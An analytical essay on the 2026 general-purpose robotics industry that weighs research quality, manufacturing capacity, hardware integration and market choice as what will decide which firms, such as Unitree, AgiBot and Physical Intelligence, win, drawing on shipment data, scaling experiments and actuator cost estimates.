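# What decides the winners in general-purpose robotics: research, manufacturing, hardware integration or choice of market

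## The industry, its companies and what winning would mean

A general-purpose robot can do many different physical tasks and learn new ones without a redesign. The best-known form is the humanoid, which has a roughly human shape, but some companies instead sell robots with two arms on a wheeled base, which may be just as general. The industry is young. It sells tens of thousands of robots a year, and its companies disagree about what to get right first.

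Programmed factory arms have welded and painted cars since the 1960s. An engineer gives the arm a list of positions, and the arm repeats them for years, to within a fraction of a millimetre. It can do this without understanding what it handles because parts arrive in the same place at the same angle and a fence keeps people out. When the product changes, someone has to rewrite the program and often replace the gripper and fixtures. A general-purpose robot recalculates its movements many times a second from its camera images and a person's instructions, so it can handle a box that lies crooked. At present, it is slower and less reliable than a programmed arm.

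A human shape does not make a robot general-purpose. A humanoid that dances to a stored routine, or that a person steers by remote control, is more like a welding arm than the general-purpose robots companies hope to sell. Market researchers count humanoids by their shape, whatever controls them, so sales figures do not separate these machines from general-purpose ones.

### What is in the robot, and how the model learns

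McKinsey's *China's humanoid robot edge* lists six groups of components in a humanoid: structural parts, rotary actuators, linear actuators, batteries, sensors, and the computers that control the rest. An actuator is the motor, gearbox and electronics that move a joint. A rotary actuator turns the joint directly, as at the shoulder, while a linear one pushes and pulls a rod. Hands need much the same parts in miniature, often with touch sensors in the fingertips, and are hard to make strong, precise and durable all at once. AgiBot, Unitree and UBTech, three large Chinese makers, develop their own hands, according to Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots* (2026). The other sensors are mostly cameras, plus instruments that measure the angle of each joint and the tilt of the body. A computer inside the robot usually handles quick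 decisions, because a robot about to drop something cannot wait for a distant server. Engineers call a robot's arrangement of joints, hands, sensors and dimensions its embodiment.

The robot foundation model, a large AI model that turns sensor input and instructions into movement, is the software that should make the robot general. Training usually starts from a model that has already learned from web images and text to connect words with what a camera shows. Engineers then collect demonstrations through teleoperation, in which a person remotely controls the robot to do a task such as folding a shirt while a computer records the camera images, joint angles and commands. For each recorded moment, the model predicts the person's next commands, often for the following second or so, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. With enough demonstrations of enough different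 tasks, the model begins to produce sensible movements in situations that nobody recorded. Some companies add a stage of trial and error, in which the robot attempts the task by itself and training strengthens whatever led to success.

Developers call such a system a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Some have recently begun to combine it with a world model, which predicts how the scene will change as well as what the robot should do, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). Either way, developers need recordings of physical action, which are not available on the web the way text is. UBTech has collected about 11 million recordings from real robots, more than 80% of them from industrial settings, according to company publicity in 中华网's *优必选中期营收12.7亿，全尺寸人形机器人收入暴增1445%，蝉联全球第一* (2026).

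### The companies

Tesla, Figure and 1X are integrated firms that design their robots' bodies and AI and also build the robots. None yet sells robots on the scale of Chinese firms. In September, the consultancy Frost & Sullivan judged that companies outside China, including Tesla and Figure, were still largely refining prototypes and using the robots in-house (Yicai Global, *Chinese Firms Dominate Global Humanoid Robot Revenue Ranking, Frost & Sullivan Says*).

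Physical Intelligence, Skild and Generalist are model labs. They mainly develop robot foundation models, which can run on other companies' robots. Unitree and AgiBot started with hardware. Unitree, based in Hangzhou, first made robot dogs, and AgiBot, based in Shanghai, was founded only in 2023. Both now sell humanoids by the thousand and are adding AI to them. Nvidia supplies all these groups. It sells chips for training models and small computers that many manufacturers put inside their robots. It also offers simulation software and robot models that anyone can download.

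The labels fit loosely, AgiBot's most of all. According to Counterpoint Research, more than 70% of its employees work in research and development, and over two-thirds of those work on the software that plans and coordinates movement. That is unusual for a company that only makes hardware, and by a strict definition AgiBot is already an integrated firm. Genesis AI, a US-French company, called itself "full stack" on Twitter, but the robot hands in its video of piano playing and Rubik's cube solving came from a Chinese manufacturer, according to the newsletter *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #6*. The newsletter instead groups companies by their source of funding. It puts Figure and 1X with Physical Intelligence, Skild and Generalist, as research labs that depend on venture capital and may run out of it before their robots are useful. Tesla, Google and Nvidia fund robotics from their own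 research budgets and can wait longer. This grouping is a good guide to which companies need results soon, but Unitree, which supports itself by selling robots, doesn't clearly fit either group.

### The market in 2026

Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026) reports that at least 16,000 more shipped in the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total to more than 38,000. Five Chinese companies held about 85% of shipments in both periods, although the five were not exactly the same in each.

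| Maker | Share of units, first half | Share of units, third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 43% | 28.8% |
| Unitree | 31% | 26.1% |
| UBTech | 4.4% | 19.8% |
| Galbot | 5% | 5.0% |
| Booster Robotics | outside the top five | 5.3% |
| Leju Robotics | 2.9% | outside the top five |

Market shares changed so much in the third quarter that the current ranking is weak evidence of who will lead in 2030. AgiBot shipped about 9,700 robots in the first half, and its third-quarter share implies roughly 4,600 more, so it roughly kept its pace while the market grew. Its lead over Unitree shrank from about 2,700 robots in the first half to a few hundred in the third quarter. UBTech shipped about 1,000 robots in the first half and more than 3,000 in the third quarter.

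The totals are uncertain. For the first half, Smart Analytics Global, a Californian research firm, counted 19,100 humanoids, while China's Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance claimed over 30,000 from Chinese vendors alone (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026). The market researcher IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026). Frost & Sullivan's total was 36,000. The head of a Chinese industry body gave a figure of more than 40,000 for China, but the body did not disclose how it counted, according to 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026).

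Much of the disagreement seems to be about what counts as a humanoid. UBTech reported sales of 16,123 humanoids in the first half, but only 921 met its own definition of a full-size intelligent humanoid. According to 中华网, that definition requires a robot to be at least 160 cm tall, have a powerful onboard chip, and be neither a toy nor remote-controlled. Frost & Sullivan counted all of the roughly 16,000, while Counterpoint credited UBTech with about a thousand. Without UBTech, the two firms' totals nearly agree, at roughly 20,000 and 21,000.

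The other 15,200 UBTech machines must have been very cheap. Frost & Sullivan put the company's humanoid revenue for the half-year at 620 million yuan. In its accounts, UBTech attributes 590 million yuan of revenue to full-size robots and related services, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. If the two figures are comparable, the small robots brought in about 30 million yuan, or about 2,000 yuan ($300) each. Robots at that price would be toys or teaching aids, and could hardly do a day's work.

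Robot counts can also differ because some include robots when they are built and others when they are shipped or sold. Unitree built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked 5,215 as sold, 廖 found in its listing prospectus. The highest of these figures is about a tenth above the lowest, though all three cover the same company and audited year. Estimates of Unitree's shipments in the first half of 2026 vary more. IDC estimates roughly 5,000, Smart Analytics Global 5,900 and Counterpoint more than 7,000. Differences in when robots are counted are unlikely to explain the whole gap, and some of it is probably guesswork.

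There is less dispute about the order of the leaders, since Counterpoint, IDC and Smart Analytics Global all put AgiBot first and Unitree second for the half-year. IDC gave Chinese vendors 95% of world shipments and Smart Analytics Global gave them more than 97%, as reported in TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026), a lead too large for any plausible change of definition to overturn.

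### Four meanings of winning

A company might win by shipping the most robots, taking the most revenue, making the most profit, or controlling a layer that other companies depend on. People who argue about the future of robotics often have different definitions of winning in mind, and current figures already show different companies ahead depending on the definition.

AgiBot ships the most units if small, cheap machines are excluded, and UBTech does if they are included. The two companies are closer in revenue than the unit figures suggest. For 2025, Counterpoint Research ranked AgiBot first, with over $140 million, while Frost & Sullivan ranked UBTech first, with about $130 million from humanoids. Frost & Sullivan again ranked UBTech ahead for the first half of 2026, with 620 million yuan. But AgiBot's co-founder Peng Zhihui put his company's revenue for the same six months at close to 2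 billion yuan, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Both can be true only if most of AgiBot's income falls outside what Frost & Sullivan count as humanoid sales. AgiBot also sells data services and other things besides robots, but the gap is large enough to make any revenue ranking provisional.

A third company, Unitree, stands out on profit. It made a net profit of 387 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026, Global Times reported, whereas UBTech lost 339 million yuan in the first six, according to figures in Gasgoo's *UBTech Reports 1.27 Billion Yuan in First-Half Revenue* (2026).

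Control of a layer is harder to measure, because the company that has it may never ship a robot. A company controls a layer when other firms must buy from it or build to its standards, regardless of which of them sells the most. Nvidia comes nearest to this today, through its computers and development tools. A model lab would have the same control if every robot needed its model. A maker of actuators or other scarce parts might also gain it, and McKinsey finds that China already has a significant share of the world's capacity to make such parts, because humanoids and electric cars have some in common. Physical Intelligence does not appear in any table of humanoid shipments, but this isn't evidence that it is losing, because its business is not selling humanoids.

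The current leaders are also all ahead in a small market. According to Koetsier, IDC put worldwide humanoid revenue for the first half at a little over $740 million and expects shipments of more than 750,000 in 2030. Counterpoint projects just over 50,000 for all of 2026. If both forecasts are roughly right, the industry will ship about fifteen times as many robots in 2030 as in 2026, and most of the buyers in 2030 have not yet chosen a supplier. *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #6* goes further, claiming that today's leader probably does not predict the eventual winner. Whether that is true depends on which advantages carry over from one stage to the next. A factory and its suppliers might carry over very well, but a temporary lead in software perhaps less so.

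### Four accounts of what will decide

According to the newsletter, which companies win will probably depend on some combination of the quality of their future research, their manufacturing capacity, their approach to hardware integration and their choice of market, along with a good deal of luck. It does not weight these factors. Each of the four has become the centre of a different account of the industry.

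Those who bet on research think that intelligence is the missing piece, and that whoever first makes a model reliable enough for ordinary work can buy or commission the bodies. Those who favor manufacturing expect good models to become common, which would give the advantage to companies that can build well-made robots cheaply and in very large numbers. Supporters of integration think a model and a body work best when one company designs them for each other, and that a firm that buys in either half will fall behind. Others think the choice of market matters most, because a company's first customers and tasks provide the money and experience for everything that follows.

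## The case that research quality decides

People who put research first argue that robots do little paid work at present because there are too few jobs they can do reliably. VerWey (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, writes that humanoids can finish a half marathon and dance at festivals but cannot handle tasks requiring dexterity, and rarely outperform people in warehouses. Robots still do best when engineers design and train them for one task. If limited ability holds the market back, a bigger factory would help little, because it would only produce more robots with the same limits. A model that could learn most manual work would open many markets at once, regardless of which company made the robots' bodies.

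Ryan Julian, who worked on robot foundation models at Google DeepMind, makes much the same case in ChinaTalk's *Why Robots are Coming*. He regards better bodies as an engineering problem that companies can solve through scale and cost reduction, and he calls the robot's brain the "key unlock". Until recently, a company needed a team of specialists to write software for each new robot job, even just picking varied objects off a belt and putting them in a box. With a foundation model, developers build the software once and then collect data for each new job. Julian thinks automation would become affordable in many more places if a business could reliably train a robot with a week to a month of data collection.

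### Levine's argument that better AI makes robots cheaper

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence and a professor at Berkeley, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that robot hardware prices had fallen during his career (*Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*). In 2014 he used a research robot called a PR2, which cost $400,000. When he started his laboratory at Berkeley, he bought arms for $30,000. Physical Intelligence now uses arms that cost about $3,000 each, and thinks manufacturers could make them for a small fraction of that. The PR2's price is not comparable with the others because it was a whole robot, with two arms and a wheeled base, but the price of an arm fell tenfold.

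Levine gave several reasons for it. Custom research equipment gave way to products made in larger numbers, engineers got better at building motorized joints, and software can make up for less precise parts. A programmed factory arm needs precise and robust parts to repeat its movements exactly, but a robot that watches its gripper through a cheap camera can see when the gripper is a few millimetres off and correct it.

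He did not say how much each cause contributed, and only the last is an effect of AI. Larger production runs would have lowered prices even for a manufacturer with mediocre models. The price history is therefore weak evidence that research decides the winners, although the mechanism is plausible. Levine expects the effect to continue. He wants to find the "minimal package" of hardware that still works, down to the number of fingers, and he imagines many companies designing bodies for different niches once a capable model can run any of them. The makers of bodies would then compete with one another, and a leading model lab could sell to all of them.

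Patel then asked why China would not win by default, if it makes the robots and labs like Levine's supply the algorithms. Levine replied that automation suits a country that wants highly educated, highly productive workers, so the United States has good reason to pursue it. Robots can also help make robots, so a country that is good at robotics can use them to build up its manufacturing. But he said this would take investment in a "balanced robotics ecosystem", covering both hardware and software. Patel objected that the loop of robots making robots would run faster in China, where the suppliers already are. Levine did not dispute this, but repeated his call for balance and said that Physical Intelligence builds many of its own things and wants a hardware plan alongside its AI plan.

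This is quite a concession from Levine, who co-founded a model lab. He explains how a better model could make robot bodies cheaper, but the company that owns the model might not be the one that gains, because a manufacturer with access to a similar model would get the same savings.

### What more data buys

The case for research also depends on continued progress. Its supporters hope that robot models will follow a scaling law, meaning that their performance will improve predictably as developers add data, computing power or internal parameters. Language models improved this way for years. If robot models do the same, companies can plan and pay for gains in general skill.

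In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the Chinese robotics company Robbyant trained its model on different amounts of data, from 3,000 to 20,000 hours of teleoperated recordings, and tested it on 25 tasks with three types of real two-armed robot. Success rose consistently with the hours of data and had not levelled off at 20,000.

The success rate was still low in absolute terms. The full test covered 100 tasks and four types of robot, and the researchers gave each model 130 demonstrations per task and then 15 attempts, with three minutes for each. Robbyant's best version completed about 17% of the attempts, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 completed 13% and Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 completed 7%. On one of the robots, Robbyant's model did one task perfectly and failed every attempt at dozens of others. The same model succeeded 87% to 89% of the time in a simulated benchmark.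 The tasks there were different, but the gap is a good reason to distrust high scores from simulation.

Xiaomi, the phone and car maker, collected more than 100,000 hours of recordings that people made with handheld grippers, without a robot. The scaling experiment in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) used at most 20,000 of those hours because computing was expensive. The researchers then gave every version of the model the same further training, mostly on recordings from actual robots, and tested it in rooms it had not seen. The robot had to put away shoes, pack bags, organize tables and tidy sofas.

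| Hours of handheld recordings | Overall success |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| About 2,500 | 53% |
| About 10,000 | 69% |
| About 20,000 | 75% |

After the first 2,500 hours, each doubling of the data removed about a fifth of the remaining failures. At that rate, raising the success rate from 75% to 99% would take around fifteen more doublings, or over 600 million hours. Four tasks and a handful of data points are too few for a reliable forecast that far out, but the calculation suggests that companies will need better methods, not just more of the same data, to reach commercial reliability. This is the experiment's strongest support for the research account.

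Some other methods already help. Enlarging Xiaomi's model from 2.6 billion to 5.1 billion parameters raised success from 61% to 75%, though doubling it again added only four points. Training for a particular task also helps. With an average of less than ten hours of data per task, the model succeeded in 75% of attempts at four new tasks, such as refilling a printer, compared with 40% for π0.5. Each model had only ten attempts per task, so the exact margin is uncertain.

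Precise work is where data gets really expensive. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, ran more than 100 training runs in simulation, with tasks such as pushing a peg into a hole. They varied the gap between peg and hole from 10 mm down to 4 mm and estimated how many demonstrations the robot needed for a given success rate. Their results fit the formula

log *N* = *m* / (*P* − *c*) + *n*

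where *N* is the number of demonstrations, *P* is the permitted error, and *m* and *n* are constants fitted to the results. The important term is *c*, the finest precision the whole system can reach. As *P* gets close to *c*, the fraction grows without limit, and *N* grows exponentially with the fraction. For the peg task, *c* was 2.35 mm. Going from a 10 mm gap to a 4 mm gap makes the fraction between four and five times as large, and a 3 mm gap would make it almost twelve times as large. Below 2.35 mm, no amount of data would be enough.

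The limit rose to 3.85 mm without a camera on the wrist, and fell to 1.27 mm when the researchers replaced cautious demonstrations, full of small corrections, with direct ones. The camera's effect fits Levine's idea that good vision can compensate for other weaknesses. But the simulated arm was the same throughout, so the experiment did not test whether software can make up for imprecise joints. It does show that a company near its limit should improve its sensors or demonstrations before it pays for more data. Much factory assembly needs sub-millimetre precision, so this kind of problem may persist in factories long after robots can tidy a sofa.

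### The newest models from American labs

Generalist has much more data than Robbyant or Xiaomi. It trained GEN-0, its first large model, on over 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation, according to *Training power laws translate to robotics*. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters stopped absorbing new information, while larger ones kept improving. But according to The Robot Report, Generalist acknowledged that GEN-0 was not good enough for commercial use. Its successor, GEN-1, used half a million hours of data and better algorithms. In April 2026, RoboHorizon's *Generalist's GEN-1 Brain Hits 99% Success, 3x Speed* reported that GEN-1 could learn a new task with about an hour of data from the robot.

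GEN-1.5, which followed in August, can attempt a task after a demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, without further training, and succeeds 59% of the time. With five minutes of data per task and a very brief round of training, it succeeds 83% of the time, according to Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*. The company calls the tasks simple and the success rates modest. Radical Ventures, which has invested in Generalist, reports that researchers at other leading labs called the model robotics' "GPT-3 moment". GPT-3, a language model, could also learn new tasks from a few examples, and its early results were similarly impressive but unreliable.

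Physical Intelligence has tested its models in its partners' businesses. In February 2026 its π0.6 model ran a laundry robot without human help 92% of the time and packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). Customers may need much more reliable robots. Even if a robot working at that pace packed 99% of items correctly, it would make a mistake about every 36 minutes, and someone would have to be nearby to fix it.

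*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, April 2026) presents Physical Intelligence's next model. Earlier versions performed best after separate training for each skill. The new model matches those specialists in speed and robustness without that training, and it can recombine skills to do new tasks, though the company describes this as "initial signs" of general capability. The model is fairly small, with just under 5 billion parameters, and builds on a language model that Google gives away. The company credits its training recipe rather than its architecture, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. During training, the model receives not only the task's name but also detailed descriptions of how to do the task and generated pictures of intermediate goals. If the recipe is responsible, the improvement came from a better idea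 rather than a larger model.

Google DeepMind did much of the early work in the field. Julian describes tests in which a robot put a toy dinosaur on a German flag. Its robot training had included neither object, but it recognized both from its model's earlier training on web data. The lab's more recent Gemini Robotics-ER model focuses on spatial and physical reasoning, according to VerWey.

None of this shows which lab leads. Robbyant and Xiaomi did not compare their models with π0.7, GEN-1.5 or Gemini Robotics, and the American companies mostly report results on tasks they chose themselves.

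### What a scaling law would mean for competition

A scaling law describes how well a method performs with a given amount of data or computing. Investors could conclude from it that more money should produce a better model, but so could the investors in every other company. Xiaomi's results suggest that followers might do fairly well. A rival that knew the method but had half as much data would have scored 69% instead of 75%.

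A company could gain more from a scaling law if its rivals could not get enough data or pay for the computing, or if it found a method that improves faster with each additional hour of data. There may also be thresholds that small competitors can't cross, as Generalist's finding about 7 billion parameters implies. Xiaomi saw nothing so abrupt, and its 2.6-billion-parameter model worked reasonably well. But that model learned from less than a tenth as much data as GEN-0, and it might have stalled with more.

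Hours of data are also a crude measure of who is ahead. Lin, Hu and colleagues found in 2024 that more varied places and objects help more than extra demonstrations in the same setting, as Xu and colleagues report. A million hours of data from one warehouse job could be less useful than a far smaller collection from homes, shops and workshops.

A smooth rise in success also doesn't imply a smooth rise in sales. A laundry may pay little for a robot that needs frequent help, and far more for one that can work alone overnight. Several years of technical progress could therefore bring in almost nothing before demand suddenly grows. This is the best reply to the observation that model labs earn so little. Physical Intelligence had no revenue when it was discussing a valuation of about $20 billion in October (Dina, 2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*). The valuation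 is evidence of what investors believe, which customers have not yet confirmed.

The company is now trying to find those customers. That same month, Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a trial service for other companies' robots. Customers upload their own recordings, and Physical Intelligence adapts a model to their task and runs it on its own servers. The service is built on the view that research quality decides the winners, since customers supply the robot and pay for the skill. Widespread use by robot makers would be better evidence for that view than any benchmark.

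But solving general skill would bring lasting power only if the solution remained scarce, so the case for research also has to assume that rivals will be slow to catch up. Julian can see why people expect the best manufacturers to win if intelligence becomes almost free. Someone could hold that view and still agree that poor models are today's bottleneck.

### Who leads in research

Published research gives a mixed picture of national strength. VerWey's figures cover 2018 to 2023 for articles and roughly the past decade for investment.

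| Country | Share of robotics articles | Average citations per article | Robotics companies that received investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 28% | 10 | 263 |
| United States | 16% | 19 | 327 |
| Japan | 7% | 6 | 47 |

Chinese researchers published far more articles than American researchers, but the average American article received about twice as many citations, so the two countries' citation totals were similar. Seven of the ten most productive academic institutions were Chinese. No Chinese firm was among the ten companies that published most, a group that included Google, Nvidia, Bosch, Honda and Samsung.

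Patents are a poorer guide. Among humanoid companies, UBTech has 609 active patents and the American firm Boston Dynamics has 455, together more than the other eight in the top ten combined, yet neither is an obvious leader in robot foundation models. VerWey also warns that the quality of Chinese robotics patents is uncertain and that applicants seldom seek protection for them abroad.

The publication figures end before most of the models described here existed, and Chinese research has improved since. Julian says that between 2017 and 2021 he could usually ignore robotics papers from Chinese labs. He now reads their abstracts carefully and keeps many of the papers. He thinks that the best Chinese work is catching up rapidly and that the typical paper may match its Western equivalent within a couple of years.

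In some published comparisons, Chinese models are already ahead of American ones. On RoboCasa365, a benchmark of simulated kitchen tasks, Xiaomi's model succeeded 57% of the time, against 22% for Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 and 17% for Physical Intelligence's π0.5. This shows that a Chinese hardware maker can surpass the American models available for it to test, though not that it leads Physical Intelligence, which released π0.5 in April 2025 and has better models now. The result is evidence against the prediction that the United States will lead in research while China leads in manufacturing.

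The eventual leader may not be a robotics specialist. In *Teach and Grow*, Nie, Liu and Wang (2026) of Shanghai Jiao Tong University used OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra to direct a robot. The model divides a task into steps, calls separate tools to plan and carry out the movements, and checks the result before continuing. With a few demonstrations and no additional training, the system succeeded 99.9% of the time on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, and 92.4% of the time on a version with various disturbances. With an ordinary robot model, developers must collect data for each unfamiliar task, train the model again and check that it can still do everything else. The system avoids this work, which the researchers call the "retraining tax".

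Those are simulation scores, and the system still relies on specialized software for grasping and contact. It also reasons repeatedly during an unfamiliar task, which costs more than running an ordinary robot model. But if the approach works as well on real robots, the most important research may come from companies that already lead in general AI. Specialist labs such as Physical Intelligence could then lose even if research decides the winners. The Chinese AI labs DeepSeek and Moonshot are also developing models for robots, according to a Financial Times report summarized in AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*.

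## The case that manufacturing capacity decides

Robots that can't do much already sell if they are cheap enough. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI hardware, has built its case for manufacturing on this. Its *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* argued in March 2025 that a company gets hardware right by building it, finding the faults and building it again, so the company that does this fastest should win. In June 2026, *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics*, by Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki, applied the argument to Unitree. Knuhtsen and Ciminelli then defended it on the ChinaTalk podcast, in Schneider's *The Robots Are Here*.

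In Knuhtsen and Ciminelli's account, a low price attracts buyers who can tolerate a poor product, and those sales pay for the next design. Because suppliers are close, new parts arrive within days and the next design follows quickly. It is better and cheaper than the last, so it attracts customers who had no use for the earlier one. They believe DJI won in drones this way, and BYD in electric cars.

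Unitree's first robot dog cost $45,000 in 2018, and its entry-level dog now starts at between $1,600 and $2,800. University laboratories were the early customers, because other walking robots cost $70,000 or more. Making the dogs gave Unitree years of practice with motors, control software and suppliers before it made a humanoid. People close to the company told Knuhtsen and colleagues that its first humanoid, the H1, was essentially a robot dog standing on two legs. The smaller G1 followed in 2024, and Nvidia, Apple and Meta have bought hundreds for research.

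This history is good evidence that selling robots for research and entertainment can pay for better robots, but much weaker evidence that those robots will go on to do useful work. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that up to 250 Unitree humanoids went into industrial pilots or deployments in 2025, less than 5% of the company's shipments that year, and people still control most such robots remotely.

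Schneider asked what would happen if American robots cost 20% more but had far better AI. Ciminelli doubted that a robot needs to be brilliant if it is "15x cheaper", and added that Chinese researchers are good at deep learning too. That multiple looks too high, since his own example was a $30,000 Unitree against a $100,000 American robot, and even a G1 sold for the cost of its parts would be only about 11 times cheaper. His better argument was that cheap machine intelligence makes factories more valuable, because a company still has to manufacture whatever the AI designs or controls. That holds even if Unitree's own models are mediocre, as long as it can get good ones elsewhere.

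### Why actuators cost so much

Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that actuators make up 50 to 70% of a humanoid's bill of materials, the total cost of its parts. A humanoid needs an actuator at every powered joint, usually more than twenty, not counting the fingers. Each actuator needs copper windings, rare-earth magnets, finely cut gears, bearings and a position sensor. The robot needs only one main battery and a few cameras, which other industries already buy by the million. A robot maker that buys its actuators also pays for shipping and the supplier's profit. If it could make them for 30% less, its total parts bill would fall by 15 to 21%.

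The choice of gears greatly affects that cost. An electric motor turns fast but with little force, whereas a shoulder or knee has to turn slowly and with a lot of force. With a gear ratio of 100:1, the motor turns a hundred times for each turn of the joint, and the gears multiply its twisting force, or torque, by almost a hundred.

Strain-wave gearing reaches such ratios in one compact unit. An oval plug spins inside a thin, flexible steel cup and presses the cup's outer teeth into a rigid toothed ring at two opposite points. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring has 202, each turn of the plug shifts the cup by two teeth, which is a hundredth of a turn. Many teeth engage at once, so the gear has almost no slack, which is why makers of precise factory arms often use it.

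A quasi-direct-drive actuator combines a large motor with a small gearbox, usually with a ratio below 20:1. The gearbox is planetary, meaning that a central gear drives several others around the inside of a toothed ring. Unitree uses this design, which MIT's Mini Cheetah robot made popular in 2018. An outside push can easily turn the motor backwards, so a leg gives a little when it hits the ground. High gearing would make the leg much stiffer, because the motor's inertia, as felt at the joint, is multiplied by the square of the gear ratio, which is 100 at 10:1 and 10,000 at 100:1.

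The drawback of quasi-direct drive is heat. To hold up the same weight, a motor with 10:1 gearing has to produce ten times as much torque as one with 100:1 gearing. Torque rises roughly in line with current, but the heat in the windings follows

heat = current² × resistance

so the same motor would need ten times the current and would give off a hundred times the heat. A bigger motor with more copper avoids most of this, though not all. Early G1s could hold 2 kg at arm's length for only a few seconds. With bent arms they managed two or three minutes, and then needed about half an hour to cool.

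| | Quasi-direct drive | Strain-wave |
|---|---|---|
| Gear ratio | Usually under 20:1 | Roughly 30:1 to 200:1 |
| Motor | Large | Small |
| Efficiency (estimate) | 95–98% | 85–90% |
| Cost (estimate) | Up to 80% lower | Higher |
| Manufacture | Standard gear cutting | About 13 steps, with hours of heat treatment |
| Main weakness | Overheats under a steady load | Expensive and hard to make well |

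The estimates are from Knuhtsen and colleagues. Their efficiency figures presumably cover the gears alone, since the heat problem is in the motor.

Unitree appears to have improved the motors by smoothing their magnetic pull, which wastes less current, and by packing in more copper. In October 2025, partway through the G1's production run, it also added cooling around the pelvis. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that the robot can now carry 5 kg with bent arms for 10 to 15 minutes and then needs 5 to 10 minutes of rest. But Knuhtsen gave Schneider lower figures in the same month: 5 minutes of work with 10 of rest, or at best 10 minutes of work with 10 to 15 of rest. The robot works at least half the time by the first set of figures and at most half by the second. The improvement is probably real, but its size is hard to judge, and the analysts had no durability tests.

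The most important difference between planetary gearboxes and strain-wave gears may be how easy they are to make. Ordinary gear-cutting machines can make a planetary gearbox, so a company can choose among many suppliers. The Japanese firm Harmonic Drive took decades to perfect strain-wave gears. Leaderdrive, a Chinese rival founded in 2003, sometimes charges a third as much, but many in the industry still consider its gears less reliable. Unitree avoided that long development by choosing the simpler planetary design. That choice also makes Unitree easier to copy, and other Chinese humanoid makers are already switching to the same approach, known as quasi-direct drive.

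### What a G1 costs

Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that a G1's parts cost $8,976 and that the robot sells for $27,300 before tax, a gross margin of 67%. They examined the design, spoke to manufacturers of every component and checked some prices with buyers and sellers. These are still outsiders' estimates, and the method isn't precise enough to justify a figure as exact as $8,976.

The 67% is also only the margin over the cost of parts. Gross margin normally accounts for assembly labor and factory costs as well, so the true figure must be lower. The price is uncertain too. SemiAnalysis gave it as $16,000 in March 2025, probably for a more basic version, and Knuhtsen and colleagues have heard of recent deals well under $20,000. At $20,000, the margin over parts would be 55%.

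Unitree's filings with the Shanghai stock exchange are better evidence that volume lowers costs. They show the gross margin on its robot dogs rising from 42% to 55% while the cost of making them fell by nearly half. Prices must therefore have dropped by about a third, so customers got much of the saving. Unitree attributed part of its advantage to bargaining power over suppliers. That advantage lasts only while Unitree buys more than its rivals, since a new company with equally large orders could ask for the same discount.

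### Suppliers down the street

According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, Unitree can turn a new actuator design into a working sample within weeks. They estimate that a Western humanoid company may need more than three months: some weeks to agree the specification, six to eight weeks for samples of the motor and gearbox, and then more time for testing and reordering. If Unitree takes four weeks per design, it could try about 26 designs in two years, while a company that needed three months could try eight. The gap would be narrower for problems that show up only with long use, because gears take just as long to wear out at either company.

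The speed comes partly from making parts in-house. Unitree develops its own motors, gearboxes, depth cameras and laser scanners. Ciminelli argued that in-house production suits a young product whose design keeps changing, and that a company should hand production to contractors only once the design has settled. The rest of the speed comes from Chinese suppliers, which are often a few hours away by train, can deliver samples the same or the next day, and charge 20 to 40% less than Western ones.

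SemiAnalysis calculated in 2025 that an arm modelled on the Danish UR5e would cost about 2.2 times as much to build in the United States as in China. Parts that are 20 to 40% cheaper in China would explain a ratio of only about 1.3 to 1.7. Either assembly and other costs account for the rest, or the estimates are not quite consistent. The American arm would still depend on Chinese materials. China makes about 90% of the world's neodymium magnets and 80% of its battery cells, but it does not dominate every component. Japan's Nabtesco supplies nearly 60% of the gearboxes for medium and large industrial robots, and several countries make servo motors, which correct their own position.

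All this is stronger evidence for China's advantage than for any one company's, because about 200 Chinese humanoid makers can use the same suppliers. Foreign companies can use them too, as long as governments allow it. The American startups Sunday Robotics, Dyna and XDOF run their hardware teams out of China, and Tesla buys parts there for its humanoid, Optimus. Ciminelli told Schneider that workers still assemble the vast majority of China's robots by hand, so the advantage does not yet come from large automated factories.

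### The learning curve

The argument for an early lead in volume relies on a pattern that economists have found in many industries. Each time a product's cumulative output doubles, its unit cost tends to fall by roughly the same percentage, the learning rate. The formula is

cost = first-unit cost × (cumulative units)^(−*b*)

where *b* = −log₂(1 − learning rate). For a learning rate of 20%, *b* is about 0.32.

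Unitree had built about 18,000 humanoids by August 2026, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date*. If the parts for each G1 cost $8,976 at that point, a tenfold increase in the total built, to 180,000, would reduce that to about $4,280. Unitree plans a factory that can make 75,000 humanoids a year and expects to spend two years building it. At full capacity, the factory would then need a little over two years to make the additional 162,000 or so.

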